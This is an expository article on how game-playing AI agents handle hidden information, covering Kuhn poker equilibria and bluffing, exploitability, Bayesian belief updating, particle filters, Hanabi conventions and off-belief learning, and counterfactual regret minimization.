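# Strategic reasoning by AI agents under imperfect information: beliefs, opponent models and theory of mind

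## Games with hidden information and what an agent has to do in them

An agent has imperfect information when it does not know something relevant that others know or have done. A poker player cannot see an opponent's cards, a house buyer does not know how high a rival bidder can go, and a negotiator seldom knows what the other side would settle for. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence study such situations as games, meaning any interaction in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The artificial agents in this research are mostly either programs built for a particular game, such as the poker systems DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, or general agents made from language models. Both have to make decisions that depend on facts they cannot observe. They can observe how other players behave, but those players may have good reason to mislead them.

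### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduces poker to a game small enough to solve completely. The deck has a jack (J), a queen (Q) and a king (K), in ascending order. Two players each put one chip, the ante, into the pot and draw one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 then either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. After a bet, player 2 must call (match the chip) or fold (give up the ante). After a check, player 2 may also check or may bet one chip. If player 2 bets, player 1 must call or fold. Neither player can raise. If neither folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other if there was no bet, or two if a bet was called.

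That makes six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so the game can play out in thirty ways. Researchers still test new agents on it because it is small enough to solve exactly but keeps poker's main difficulty. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), for example, uses it to test language models.

When player 2 holds a queen and faces a bet, the opponent may have a jack or a king. These two situations form one information set, the set of all situations that look the same to the agent that has to act. Player 2 cannot plan to call against the jack and fold against the king, because a plan has to treat every situation in an information set the same way. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each action in each information set. A belief is a probability distribution over what is hidden. Before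 anyone acts, a player with a queen should believe that the opponent has a jack with probability one half and a king with probability one half.

### The equilibrium, and why it contains bluffs

The table shows Kuhn's solution. Each entry is the probability that a player puts a chip in, by betting or calling. Player 1 can choose any value of *a* from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | Player 1, opening | Player 1, after check and bet | Player 2, after a check | Player 2, after a bet |
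|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | *a* | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| K | 3*a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The game is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to player 1. This is easiest to calculate with *a* = 0, where player 1 always checks first. With a jack, player 1 then averages −1 against either a queen or a king; with a queen, +2/3 against a jack and −4/3 against a king; and with a king, +4/3 against a jack and +1 against a queen. These results add up to −1/3, and dividing by the six equally likely deals gives −1/18. Kuhn thought it plausible that the disadvantage comes from having to act first.

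A best response is the policy that earns the most against given policies of the others. In a Nash equilibrium every player's policy is a best response to the rest, so that, as Nash and Shapley wrote in the same volume as Kuhn, "no player can improve his expectation by changing his own choice". This condition produces the odd fractions in the table. Player 1 bets kings three times as often as jacks, so when player 2 holds a queen, one bet in four is a bluff with a jack. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, so it loses one chip on average, the same as folding. If player 1 bluffed less, player 2 would fold every queen, and player 1 would win only the ante with a king. If player 1 bluffed more, player 2 would call with every queen, and player 1 would lose two chips on each bluff against one.

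Player 2 likewise calls at a rate that makes player 1 indifferent between betting and checking a jack. If player 2 calls with a queen one time in three, betting a jack against a queen breaks even on average, while betting it against a king loses two chips. The average loss over the two cards is one chip, the same as player 1 loses by checking. Bluffing in this game therefore follows from a few lines of arithmetic, although Kuhn remarked that people had supposed it put poker beyond mathematics.

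Player 1 can play optimally without bluffing (*a* = 0), but then must never open by betting with a king either, because the bet would reveal the card. Player 2 must still bluff with a third of the jacks. When Kuhn made the bet larger than the ante but smaller than twice the ante, player 1's optimal policy no longer included bluffing, though player 2's did. At exactly twice the ante, he found a solution in which neither player bluffs.

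### What predictability costs

Suppose player 1 plays honestly, betting every king, checking every jack and queen, and folding both to any bet. Player 2 can counter this by folding every queen to a bet and betting every jack after a check. Player 1's queens then fold to player 2's jacks, and player 1's kings win only the ante. Player 1 loses 1/3 of a chip per hand, six times the equilibrium loss. If player 1 instead bets every jack and king and calls with every queen, the loss is also 1/3 against an opponent who never bluffs and always calls with a queen. Kuhn's payoff matrix shows that every deterministic policy for player 1 loses at least 1/6 of a chip per hand in the worst case.

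Exploitability measures this weakness. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define it as the extra payoff, relative to equilibrium, that an opponent can get by countering a policy optimally. For the honest player 1 it is 1/3 − 1/18, or 5/18. The computer scientist Samuel Sokota, in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), describes such an opponent as one that does not know the player's hand but knows how the player would act with any hand. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, have this opponent play half the time in each seat. An honest player 2 has an exploitability of 4/18, so the average for honest play across both seats is 1/4 of a chip per hand.

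Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, computed that figure for an opponent they call the nit and for other caricatures of human players. They also calculated what an equilibrium policy earns from each. All results are in chips per hand, averaged over the two seats.

| Opponent | Habit | Best response earns | Equilibrium policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nit | Bets and calls only with a king | 0.250 | 0.000 |
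| Maniac | Bets every jack and king, calls with every queen and king | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| Calling station | Bets only kings, calls with almost anything | 0.375 | 0.096 |
| Folder | Never bets, never calls | 1.000 | 0.144 |

Equilibrium play gains nothing from the nit or the maniac, although both play badly, because their mistakes all lie in choices where the equilibrium has made both options equally good, such as whether to call with a queen. It profits only from outright blunders, like folding a king or calling with a jack. Equilibrium play is safe, but against weak players it is often far from the best an agent could do.

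Trying to win more by exploiting an opponent has its own risk, because a best response to one player can do badly against another. The best response to the honest player 1 wins 1/3 of a chip from that player, but it loses 1/3 of a chip to a player 1 who bluffs with every jack, calls with every queen, and checks every king in order to call later.

### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy secures the value of the game against any opponent, and an agent can compute it in advance without knowing who that opponent will be. This is why worst-case guarantees are the usual aim. Maximising the expected return directly would require a particular opponent or a known mix of opponents, and Rudolph and colleagues point out that such a mix may not exist.

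In a cooperative situation the agents want the same outcome and only their knowledge or their choices differ. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass safely. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but a driver who follows the first convention and meets one who follows the second will crash. Half an equilibrium guarantees nothing here, and an agent has to work out which convention its partner follows. (The word has an older sense: Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, applied "cooperative" to theories about coalitions. In work on AI agents it usually means shared interests.)

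Most dealings outside games are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller, for example, both gain from a sale but disagree about the price. Exploitability is a poor guide in such cases because it measures the damage from an opponent whose only aim is the agent's loss, and a real seller doesn't have that aim. A buyer who guarded against such an opponent might turn down every good deal. The buyer instead needs to form an idea of what this seller wants, without being told.

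### Unknown goals as unknown types

Suppose a house is worth 120 to the buyer. A seller in a hurry accepts 80, and a seller with time accepts nothing below 100. An offer of 100 always succeeds and gains the buyer 20. An offer of 80 gains 40, but only if the seller is in a hurry. If three sellers in ten are in a hurry, offering 80 gains 12 on average, so the buyer should offer 100. If six in ten are, offering 80 gains 24 on average, so the buyer should offer 80.

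A seller in a hurry wants to appear patient, so the buyer has to consider what the seller thinks the buyer believes, and the seller has to consider that in turn. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, John Harsanyi (1967) blamed this infinite regress for slow progress in the theory of such games. His example was two firms competing on price, each unsure of the other's costs and finances and of how much the other knew.

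Harsanyi dealt with beliefs about beliefs by adding a lottery at the start of the game. The lottery draws each firm's costs, its resources and how much it learns about its rival, which together make up the firm's "type". Each firm sees only its own type, but both know the lottery's probabilities. From these probabilities and its own type, each firm can compute a belief about its rival, and all the further levels of belief follow from the same distribution. The deal in Kuhn poker is a lottery of this sort, with six equally likely pairs of cards. A player who sees a queen infers that the opponent is equally likely to hold a jack or a king.

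Harsanyi distinguished incomplete information, where players do not know the rules or one another's payoffs, from imperfect information, where they have not seen some earlier move. His lottery turns incomplete information into imperfect information by treating an unknown goal as a card that chance has dealt face down, so the methods that work for poker apply in principle.

Harsanyi's approach assumes that every player knows the probability distribution from which the players' types are drawn. This is a safe assumption about a deck of cards but a strong one about a stranger's goals. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* notes controversy over how equilibria built on such a shared distribution relate to ordinary subjective probability. An artificial agent usually has to estimate the distribution itself, and its list of possible types may leave out the one it meets. Researchers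 also use the idea more loosely than Harsanyi did. In some experiments in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), the payoffs are visible and the hidden quantity is the opponent's habits of play.

### The agent's jobs

Player 2, holding a queen and facing a bet, must do on a small scale everything that an agent in a larger game must do. The agent must first identify what is hidden and list the possibilities, because it cannot reason about one it has not listed. Here the hidden information is one card out of two; in other settings it may be a goal, a secret role or a rival's budget. The agent must then keep a belief over these possibilities, revise it as the others act, and predict what the others do, or would do, in each case. Finally, it must choose an action. If *p* is the probability that player 1 holds the jack, a call earns 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average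 and a fold earns −1, so player 2 should call when *p* is above 1/4.

The agent's last job is to check the result, which is hard. Against an equilibrium opponent, that call loses three times in four but is still not a mistake. If player 2 folds, the other card stays face down, so player 2 never learns whether the fold was right. An agent therefore needs many hands to judge its play, or a game small enough for someone to compute the agent's exploitability.

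The jobs depend on one another. Player 2's estimate that one bet in four comes from a jack depends on the prediction that player 1 bluffs at the equilibrium rate. The nit bets only with a king, so calling with the queen loses a chip. Player 2's belief can be no more accurate than the opponent model it is based on. An agent can also do one job well and fail at the next. Sobotka and colleagues found that language models lose accuracy when they form beliefs from what they observe, and again when they act on those beliefs.

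Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to predict their actions from these. Some predictions don't need it. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function from the observed history to a prediction of some property, which can be as simple as how often the agent bets. Counting works while the situation repeats, but in a new situation there are no relevant counts, and it helps to know what the other agent wants and believes, including what it believes about the agent modelling it. *Poker Arena* (2026), a set of poker tests for language models, treats theory of mind as the ability that drives the reading of an opponent. Strong play alone does not prove that an agent has this ability, because a program can bluff at exactly the right rate by looking up the twelve numbers in Kuhn's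 table, without attributing beliefs to anyone.

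## Keeping a belief about what is hidden

### Reading cards from actions

Before anyone acts in Kuhn poker, a player 2 with a queen gives the opponent's jack and king a probability of one half each. A bet from player 1 shifts these figures only because player 1 bets some cards more often than others. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the size of the shift. The player multiplies the probability of each possibility by its likelihood, which is how probable the new evidence would be if that possibility were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When the evidence is another agent's action, the likelihood comes from that agent's policy:

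P(card | action) = P(card) × π(action | card) ÷ Σ [P(card′) × π(action | card′)]

Here π(action | card) is the probability that the opponent takes this action with that card, and the sum runs over every card the opponent could hold.

Suppose player 2 holds a queen, and player 1 always bets with a king and bets with a jack one time in three. The jack gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and the king a weight of 1/2, so the chance of a jack after a bet is 1/6 out of 4/6, or 1/4. At that probability, calling and folding both lose one chip on average. If player 1 instead bets with a jack two times in three, the jack's weight doubles to 1/3 and its chance rises to 2/5. Calling then loses 0.4 of a chip on average, which is 0.6 better than folding. Player 2 sees the same card and the same bet in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from player 1's policy.

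A check can also be evidence about player 1's card. In Kuhn's equilibrium with *a* = 1/3, player 1 bets every king, so a player 2 who holds the queen and sees a check knows that player 1 has the jack. With *a* = 0, player 1 checks every card, so player 2's belief that player 1 has the jack stays at one half.

### What the cards alone leave out

Player 2 could also ignore the betting and keep its belief at one half. This is correct if the opponent bets equally often with every card, because the likelihoods then cancel out, but it ignores useful information against any other opponent.

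The cooperative card game Hanabi can be used to measure how much it helps an agent to keep a belief about what is hidden. Its 50 cards come in five colours and five ranks, and the team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. If a played card fits no stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

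In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each play was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In their worked example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The red stack needs a 2 and the blue stack needs a 4. Eight cards that fit the hints are still out of sight, and three of them are playable, so the play should fail with probability 5/8. They proved that this literal belief is exactly right if the shuffle is fair, the player acts only on the record of the game, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what a hint points out.

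Human partners don't choose hints that way. In 9,017 plays by people on a public Hanabi site, the literal belief predicted that 31.4% would fail, but only 5.3% did. For cards that no hint had pointed to, the figures were 68.5% and 22.3%. Always playing the card that was safest under the literal belief would have failed 15.6% of the time, which is still more often than people failed. Fukushima and colleagues call the difference between predicted and actual failures the convention gap. The gap doesn't directly measure clever inference, because a partner who just prefers to hint at playable cards will also produce one.

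The gap between predicted and actual failure rates also depended on the partner. When people played with each of three programs, the literal belief predicted similar failure rates, 38% to 41%. The actual rate was 14.4% with a program that reasons about intentions and 34.4% with one that does not.

### Updating a range hand by hand

A range lists one probability for each hand a player could hold. To update it, an agent multiplies each entry by the probability that the player would take the observed action with that hand, then rescales the entries to sum to 1. The table shows player 1's range in Kuhn's equilibrium with *a* = 1/6 as player 1 checks, player 2 bets, and player 1 calls.

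| Player 1's card | At the start | Chance of checking | After the check | Chance of calling | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1/3 | 5/6 | 5/14 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1/3 | 1 | 6/14 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| K | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/14 | 1 | 1/2 |

These figures use only player 1's actions. Player 2 must also rule out their own card. If player 2 bluffed with a jack, player 1 is now equally likely to have a queen or a king, while a player 2 holding the king knows that player 1 called with the queen.

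The update requires player 1's policy for all three cards, including the two that player 1 doesn't hold. Updating a belief about complete deals also requires the players' policies for cards they don't hold. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023) defines the reach probability of a history as the product of the probabilities of every chance event and player action leading to it. Dividing each history's reach probability by the total for all histories that fit the public record gives the joint range. Poker programs that search ahead start from this information, represented as a public belief state.

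Two-player Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands, so a program can store them all. In Skat, a German card game for three, a player may face up to 2.8 billion possible states before the first card is played, and the board game Stratego has more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements of pieces. Even finding one possibility can be hard. Solinas and colleagues constructed a game in which one player secretly sets true-or-false variables, and every later turn publicly reveals a logical condition that the settings satisfy. To find a single history that fits the revealed conditions, an observer has to solve a satisfiability problem, for which no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

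### Sampling possible states

When there are too many possibilities to list, an agent can work with a sample of them. *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2019) did this for Skat. It sampled 20,000 possible deals and weighted each by the product of the probabilities of all the bids and card plays the other players had made. These probabilities came from neural networks trained on human games. In suit games, where one suit and the jacks are trumps, the method gained 10.4 tournament points per game against the same program without inference.

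A particle filter carries its sample, whose members are called particles, from one step to the next instead of starting afresh at every decision. With 1,000 particles, a player 2 with a queen would start with about 500 jacks and 500 kings. When player 1 bets, each jack gets a weight of 1/3 and each king a weight of 1. The filter then resamples, drawing 1,000 new particles in proportion to these weights. About 250 are jacks and 750 are kings, which reproduces the 1/4 chance of a jack. In longer games, the filter also simulates how each state might have changed since the last observation. It uses the opponent's policy to weight the particles when the agent sees the opponent's action, and to simulate the action when it is hidden.

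Particle filters need no training, work with any game the agent can simulate, and can represent a belief of any shape. However, Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) note in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* that the number of particles needed can grow exponentially with the number of hidden variables. Resampling copies likely states and drops unlikely ones, but never adds a state that the sample lacked. Over many steps, the sample can therefore shrink to copies of a few states, a failure known as impoverishment.

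### Networks that generate hidden states

The alternative is to train a neural network to produce likely hidden states directly. The training data come from self-play, because the program that runs both sides can record what each side could not see. The Stratego program Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, has such a belief network. The network receives what one player knows and predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, conditioning each prediction on the earlier ones. Each run produces a complete arrangement that the program can use in its search.

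Predicting the pieces one after another matters because hidden facts often depend on each other. An earlier Skat program estimated the location of each card separately and multiplied the results. Suppose a player's actions indicate that they hold exactly one of the two black jacks, with either equally likely. Separate estimates give each jack a probability of one half. Multiplying them assigns a probability of one quarter to holding both jacks and one quarter to holding neither, so half of the belief goes to hands that the evidence has ruled out. Separate estimates are faster, though, and Rebstock and colleagues' program took about five times as long per move as the earlier one.

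Generating states can take much less computation than maintaining an exact belief. In Hanabi, *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) kept 55% of the benefit of exact search with about one thirty-sixth of the computation, and 91% with a little over a fifth. But a network trained on one policy's games has that policy built into its predictions. Sokota and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to help their belief network handle positions that unfamiliar opponents reach.

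*Neural Bayesian Filtering*, by Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2025), combines the two methods. It stores the belief as a list of numbers, from which a network generates new particles at every step. The filter simulates and weights these particles in the usual way, and another network compresses the result into the next list. The filter uses the opponent's policy only in the simulation, so a user can change the policy without retraining the networks, as long as the resulting beliefs resemble those in the training data.

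This was tested on evaders moving through an arena, observed by one distance sensor that did not reveal which reading belonged to which evader. With one evader, an ordinary particle filter did best, with an error of 1.09 against 1.28 for the learned filter. With five evaders, the ordinary filter's error was 1.69 and the learned filter's was 0.93, although the ordinary filter used sixteen times as many particles. A method that assumes a single bell-shaped distribution, and needs much less computation, had a slightly lower error of 0.90, but it gave the true positions a lower probability density. Relative to the particle filter, the learned filter did worst on a single evader that kept to the walls, probably because its training had rarely covered beliefs of that shape.

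A better belief does not guarantee better play. Rebstock and colleagues also tried a Skat program that cheated by assigning all probability to the true deal. It lost to the program with separate card estimates in two of the three types of game. They did not explain the result. However, their search evaluated each deal as if every player could see all the cards, and certainty about the deal may have made that error worse.

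### How beliefs go wrong

The most basic failure is to assume the wrong policy. If player 2 expects player 1 to bet one jack in three, but player 1 bets two in three, player 2 may fold queens when it should call. The frequency of bets can reveal the mistake, because when player 2 holds a queen, it should see a bet in two-thirds of hands under the assumed policy and five-sixths under the real one. More generally, an agent can record how probable its belief made each new observation. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) uses this likelihood to measure the quality of an update. A long run of events that the agent thought improbable suggests that its model is wrong, and the agent can then estimate the opponent's policy from the opponent's play.

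A program's policy can also change during a game if training continues, as it does in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026). The program's belief network then has to be trained at the same time, because otherwise the program would weight hidden states by how often they occurred under its old policy.

Even a correct belief is risky if the agent treats it as fixed. At the Kuhn equilibrium, player 2's belief of 1/4 makes calling and folding equally good, so a program that only maximises its return against that belief may fold every queen. Player 1 can then bet every jack, which makes the belief wrong. Kubicek and colleagues demonstrate the same problem in a version of matching pennies, where every strategy looks equally good under the equilibrium belief, although the opponent can exploit most of them. Rebstock and colleagues warn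 that drawing inferences from an opponent's actions makes a player more exploitable, because a clever opponent can choose actions that mislead it.

Probabilities of zero cause a different problem. If player 2 assumes that player 1 never bluffs, one bet reduces the probability of a jack to zero, and no later evidence can raise it, because any likelihood multiplied by zero is zero. In the equilibrium with *a* = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet, so if a bet comes anyway, every weight is zero and Bayes' rule is undefined. One remedy is to assume that other agents occasionally act at random. If player 2 expects an honest player who chooses between betting and checking at random one time in ten, a bet lowers the probability of a jack to 5%, which later evidence can still raise.

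A particle filter can reach the same dead end by chance, when the true state was possible but no particle represented it. A low effective sample size is an early sign of this. It is calculated as roughly 1 ÷ Σ*w*², where the weights *w* add up to one. In the example with 1,000 particles, it falls to 800 after the bet, and it would be close to 1 if one particle carried nearly all the weight. Resampling makes the weights equal again, so the formula then gives the full 1,000 even if all the particles are copies of one state. An agent should therefore also count how many different states remain.

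*Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes one repair, which is to add new particles that fit the latest observations. Such states may be hard to find, as the satisfiability game shows, and an agent that can't find them needs a fallback. The planner in *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* switches to a default policy when no particles remain. The Hanabi program in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) does much the same when its belief network generates no hand that fits the public record.

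Counting the same evidence twice is harder to notice, because the belief still looks reasonable. Suppose player 2 learns from past records that one bet in four comes from a jack, uses this as a prior, and then applies Bayes' rule to the bet. The records already account for the bet, so this update counts it twice and wrongly lowers the chance of a jack from 1/4 to 1/10. This makes calling appear to be worth −1.6 instead of −1. The error shows up as overconfidence, since events that the agent rates at 10% happen 25% of the time. But an agent that folds because of such a belief never sees the cards that would correct it. Sobotka and colleagues found a separate problem in language models, whose updates drift away from Bayes' rule over long interactions.

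### Conventions that only one team knows

Partners who want the same result have no reason to mislead each other, but their beliefs can still be fragile. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a Hanabi hint that a card is green. Literally, the hint gives only the card's colour, but if the partners have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, it also means "play this card". Under such an agreement, silence is informative too, because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out, the absence of a signal indicates that none of the situations that call for it has arisen.

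Agents trained in self-play develop such conventions without an outside check. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card. Within the team, updating beliefs on this hint is good Bayesian reasoning because the likelihoods are correct. A partner from another training run may use "blue" for something else, and then every inference from the hint is wrong.

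Off-belief learning removes this dependence by having the agent interpret all past actions as if a fixed policy, π<sub>0</sub>, had produced them, while assuming that its own new policy, π<sub>1</sub>, will produce all future ones. If π<sub>0</sub> acts at random without regard to anyone's cards, past actions have the same likelihood whatever is hidden, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule. This leaves the agent with a belief based only on its observations, which Hu and colleagues call the grounded belief. The agent can still plan on its partner acting sensibly from now on.

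A small game from the same work shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, which lowers the pair's reward by 5, or stop the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess, which earns the pair 10 if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or stop for 0.5. Agents trained in self-play learned to use the light as a code, since switching it on carries no penalty. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate runs, about half of the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10, because some runs had settled on "on means dog" and others on the opposite. Under off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so Alice removes the barrier and every pair earns 5. If Alice were simply trained against a random partner, she would stop the game at once, because she would expect Bob to guess at random even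 after seeing the pet.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues first train a belief network on random play to predict the agent's own hand. During training, they repeatedly draw an imagined hand from this network, use it to simulate the agent's action and the partner's reply, and train the agent on the outcome. In theory, the same starting policy π<sub>0</sub> and training settings always lead to the same first-level policy π<sub>1</sub>, so separate runs should be compatible. They can then repeat the process with π<sub>1</sub> as the new π<sub>0</sub>, which reintroduces conventions one step at a time. The table gives average scores out of 25.

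| Training method | Same agent | Agents from separate runs | Partner imitating humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, a self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play prevents only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, such as colours. The SAD agents used a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain a drop as large as 24 points to 2.5. Doing without conventions lowers the level 1 score by about three points compared with the best self-play, and level 4 recovers nearly all of that loss.

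The conventions that emerge this way differ slightly from human ones. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared five levels of these agents with players from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. The convention gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, against 26.2 for the human players. Most of the remaining difference came from hints that touch one card but convey something about another. After a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61 points for the humans but only 14 for level 5. Level 5 still scored higher than the average human game, 24.2 against 18.5, so a larger gap does not mean stronger play.

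A policy that works well with strangers can also do poorly with a partner that follows a fixed convention. With a partner that used ranks to signal which card to play, level 4 of off-belief learning scored 14.5. Other-Play agents scored 22.8 with the same partner, because it came from their own set of training runs and shared their convention. Hu and colleagues note that people often adapt to each other and introduce new conventions during a game, which off-belief learning does not capture.

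## Computing a strategy that no opponent can exploit

An agent that meets a stranger has no opponent model on which to base its beliefs. In a two-player zero-sum game it can manage without one, by choosing the policy whose worst possible result is best. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max<sub>π₁</sub> min<sub>π₂</sub> *u*(π₁, π₂) = min<sub>π₂</sub> max<sub>π₁</sub> *u*(π₁, π₂)

where *u* is player 1's average payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. The left side is the most that player 1 can guarantee against an opponent who knows π₁ and makes the best possible reply. The right side is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 after committing to a policy first. Since the two sides are equal, an agent with an equilibrium policy could publish it and lose nothing. In Kuhn poker both sides are −1/18 of a chip.

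An agent with zero exploitability at least breaks even on average if the players take each seat half of the time. Zero exploitability is rarely achievable in large games, but Rudolph and colleagues note that in complex games, low exploitability tends to be enough to beat real opponents reliably.

### Why naive self-play can go in circles

An agent can try to find such a policy by playing a copy of itself and learning whatever wins. This works well in chess but can fail completely in rock-paper-scissors. If the copy plays rock, the agent learns to play paper. The updated copy then plays paper, so the agent learns scissors, and then rock again. The policy is deterministic at every stage, so an opponent who knows it can win every round.

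Taking smaller steps doesn't solve the problem. Policy gradient methods shift a policy's probabilities gradually towards actions that earn high rewards. In rock-paper-scissors, when rock is slightly too common, paper wins more often than it loses, so the policy shifts towards paper, and then towards scissors. It circles around the equilibrium of one third each instead of settling there. In poker, the rates of bluffing and calling can cycle in the same way.

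### Regret matching

Regret matching uses the whole history of play instead of only the latest policy. An action's regret for one round is the payoff it would have earned minus the payoff the player received, with the opponent's action held fixed. The player adds up each action's regrets over all rounds, then picks among the actions with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, the player picks uniformly at random.

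*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example in which a player shows rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The player therefore plays paper next with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then shows scissors and loses to rock, that round adds 1 to rock's total regret and 2 to paper's. The totals for rock, paper and scissors become 1, 3 and 2, and the new probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

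An opponent who kept the same totals could predict the bias in each round and exploit it, so regret matching alone is not safe in live play. It is useful in self-play, before the agent faces other opponents. Two copies play each other many times, and the program keeps the average of the policies each copy used.

The average policy is safe when both players have low regret. Let *ū* be player 1's average payoff during self-play, and suppose that neither player's average regret exceeds a small number ε. Then no fixed policy would have earned player 1 more than *ū* + ε against player 2's average policy, and no fixed policy of player 2 could have held player 1's average policy below *ū* − ε. The value of the game lies between these two limits, which are 2ε apart, so player 1's average policy guarantees that value to within 2ε. The argument depends on one player's gain being the other's loss, because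 otherwise the two limits would not refer to the same *ū*.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Regret matching on whole policies soon becomes impractical. A Kuhn player's six information sets already allow 64 deterministic policies, and every further information set with two actions doubles the number. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* in 2007, instead runs regret matching separately in each information set. It works as follows:

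1. All regret totals start at zero and every policy starts uniform.
2. For each information set *I* and each action *a*, the program computes the counterfactual value *v*(*I*, *a*) = Σ *r*(*h*) × *u*(*h*, *a*). The sum runs over the situations *h* in the information set. The weight *r*(*h*) is the probability that chance and the opponent's actions lead to *h*, and *u*(*h*, *a*) is the average payoff if the player takes action *a* there and both players then follow their current policies.
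3. The action's regret is *v*(*I*, *a*) minus the average of *v* under the current policy. The program adds it to the running total *R*(*I*, *a*).
4. The next policy is π(*a* | *I*) = *R*<sup>+</sup>(*I*, *a*) ÷ Σ *R*<sup>+</sup>(*I*, *b*), where *R*<sup>+</sup> is the total, or zero if the total is negative, and the sum runs over all actions *b*. If every *R*<sup>+</sup> is zero, the policy is uniform.
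5. After many iterations of steps 2 to 4, the program returns the average policy. Each iteration's policy counts in proportion to the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead to that information set.

"Counterfactual" refers to the weight *r*(*h*), which leaves out the player's own probabilities, as if the player had set out to reach *I*. If the weight included them, a player who currently avoids a situation would stop learning how to act in it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets in the separate information sets, so the player can keep total regret low by reducing the regret in each set.

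### One update by hand

One example is player 2's decision in Kuhn poker when holding a queen and facing a bet in the first iteration. Each deal has probability 1/6, and player 1's policy is still uniform, so player 1 bets half of the time with any card.

| Player 1's card | Weight | Payoff of calling | Payoff of folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | +2 | −1 |
| K | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | −2 | −1 |

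Calling has a counterfactual value of 2/12 − 2/12 = 0, and folding has a counterfactual value of −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. Player 2 currently calls half the time and folds half the time, for an average of −1/12. The regret is therefore +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Only calling has a positive total regret, so player 2 always calls in the next iteration.

That is too often, since the equilibrium rate is one third. Player 1 overshoots as well. If the program updates both players at once, player 1's probability of betting a jack rises from 1/2 to 1 after the first iteration, because an opponent who folds half the time makes bluffing attractive. But player 2 now calls with every queen and king, so each bluff loses two chips. The second update therefore lowers the probability to 3/8.

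The current policies can keep swinging like this while their averages approach equilibrium. For player 2's queen, the average rate of calling approaches 1/3. Neller and Lanctot say the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR is that the final policy is not the solution.

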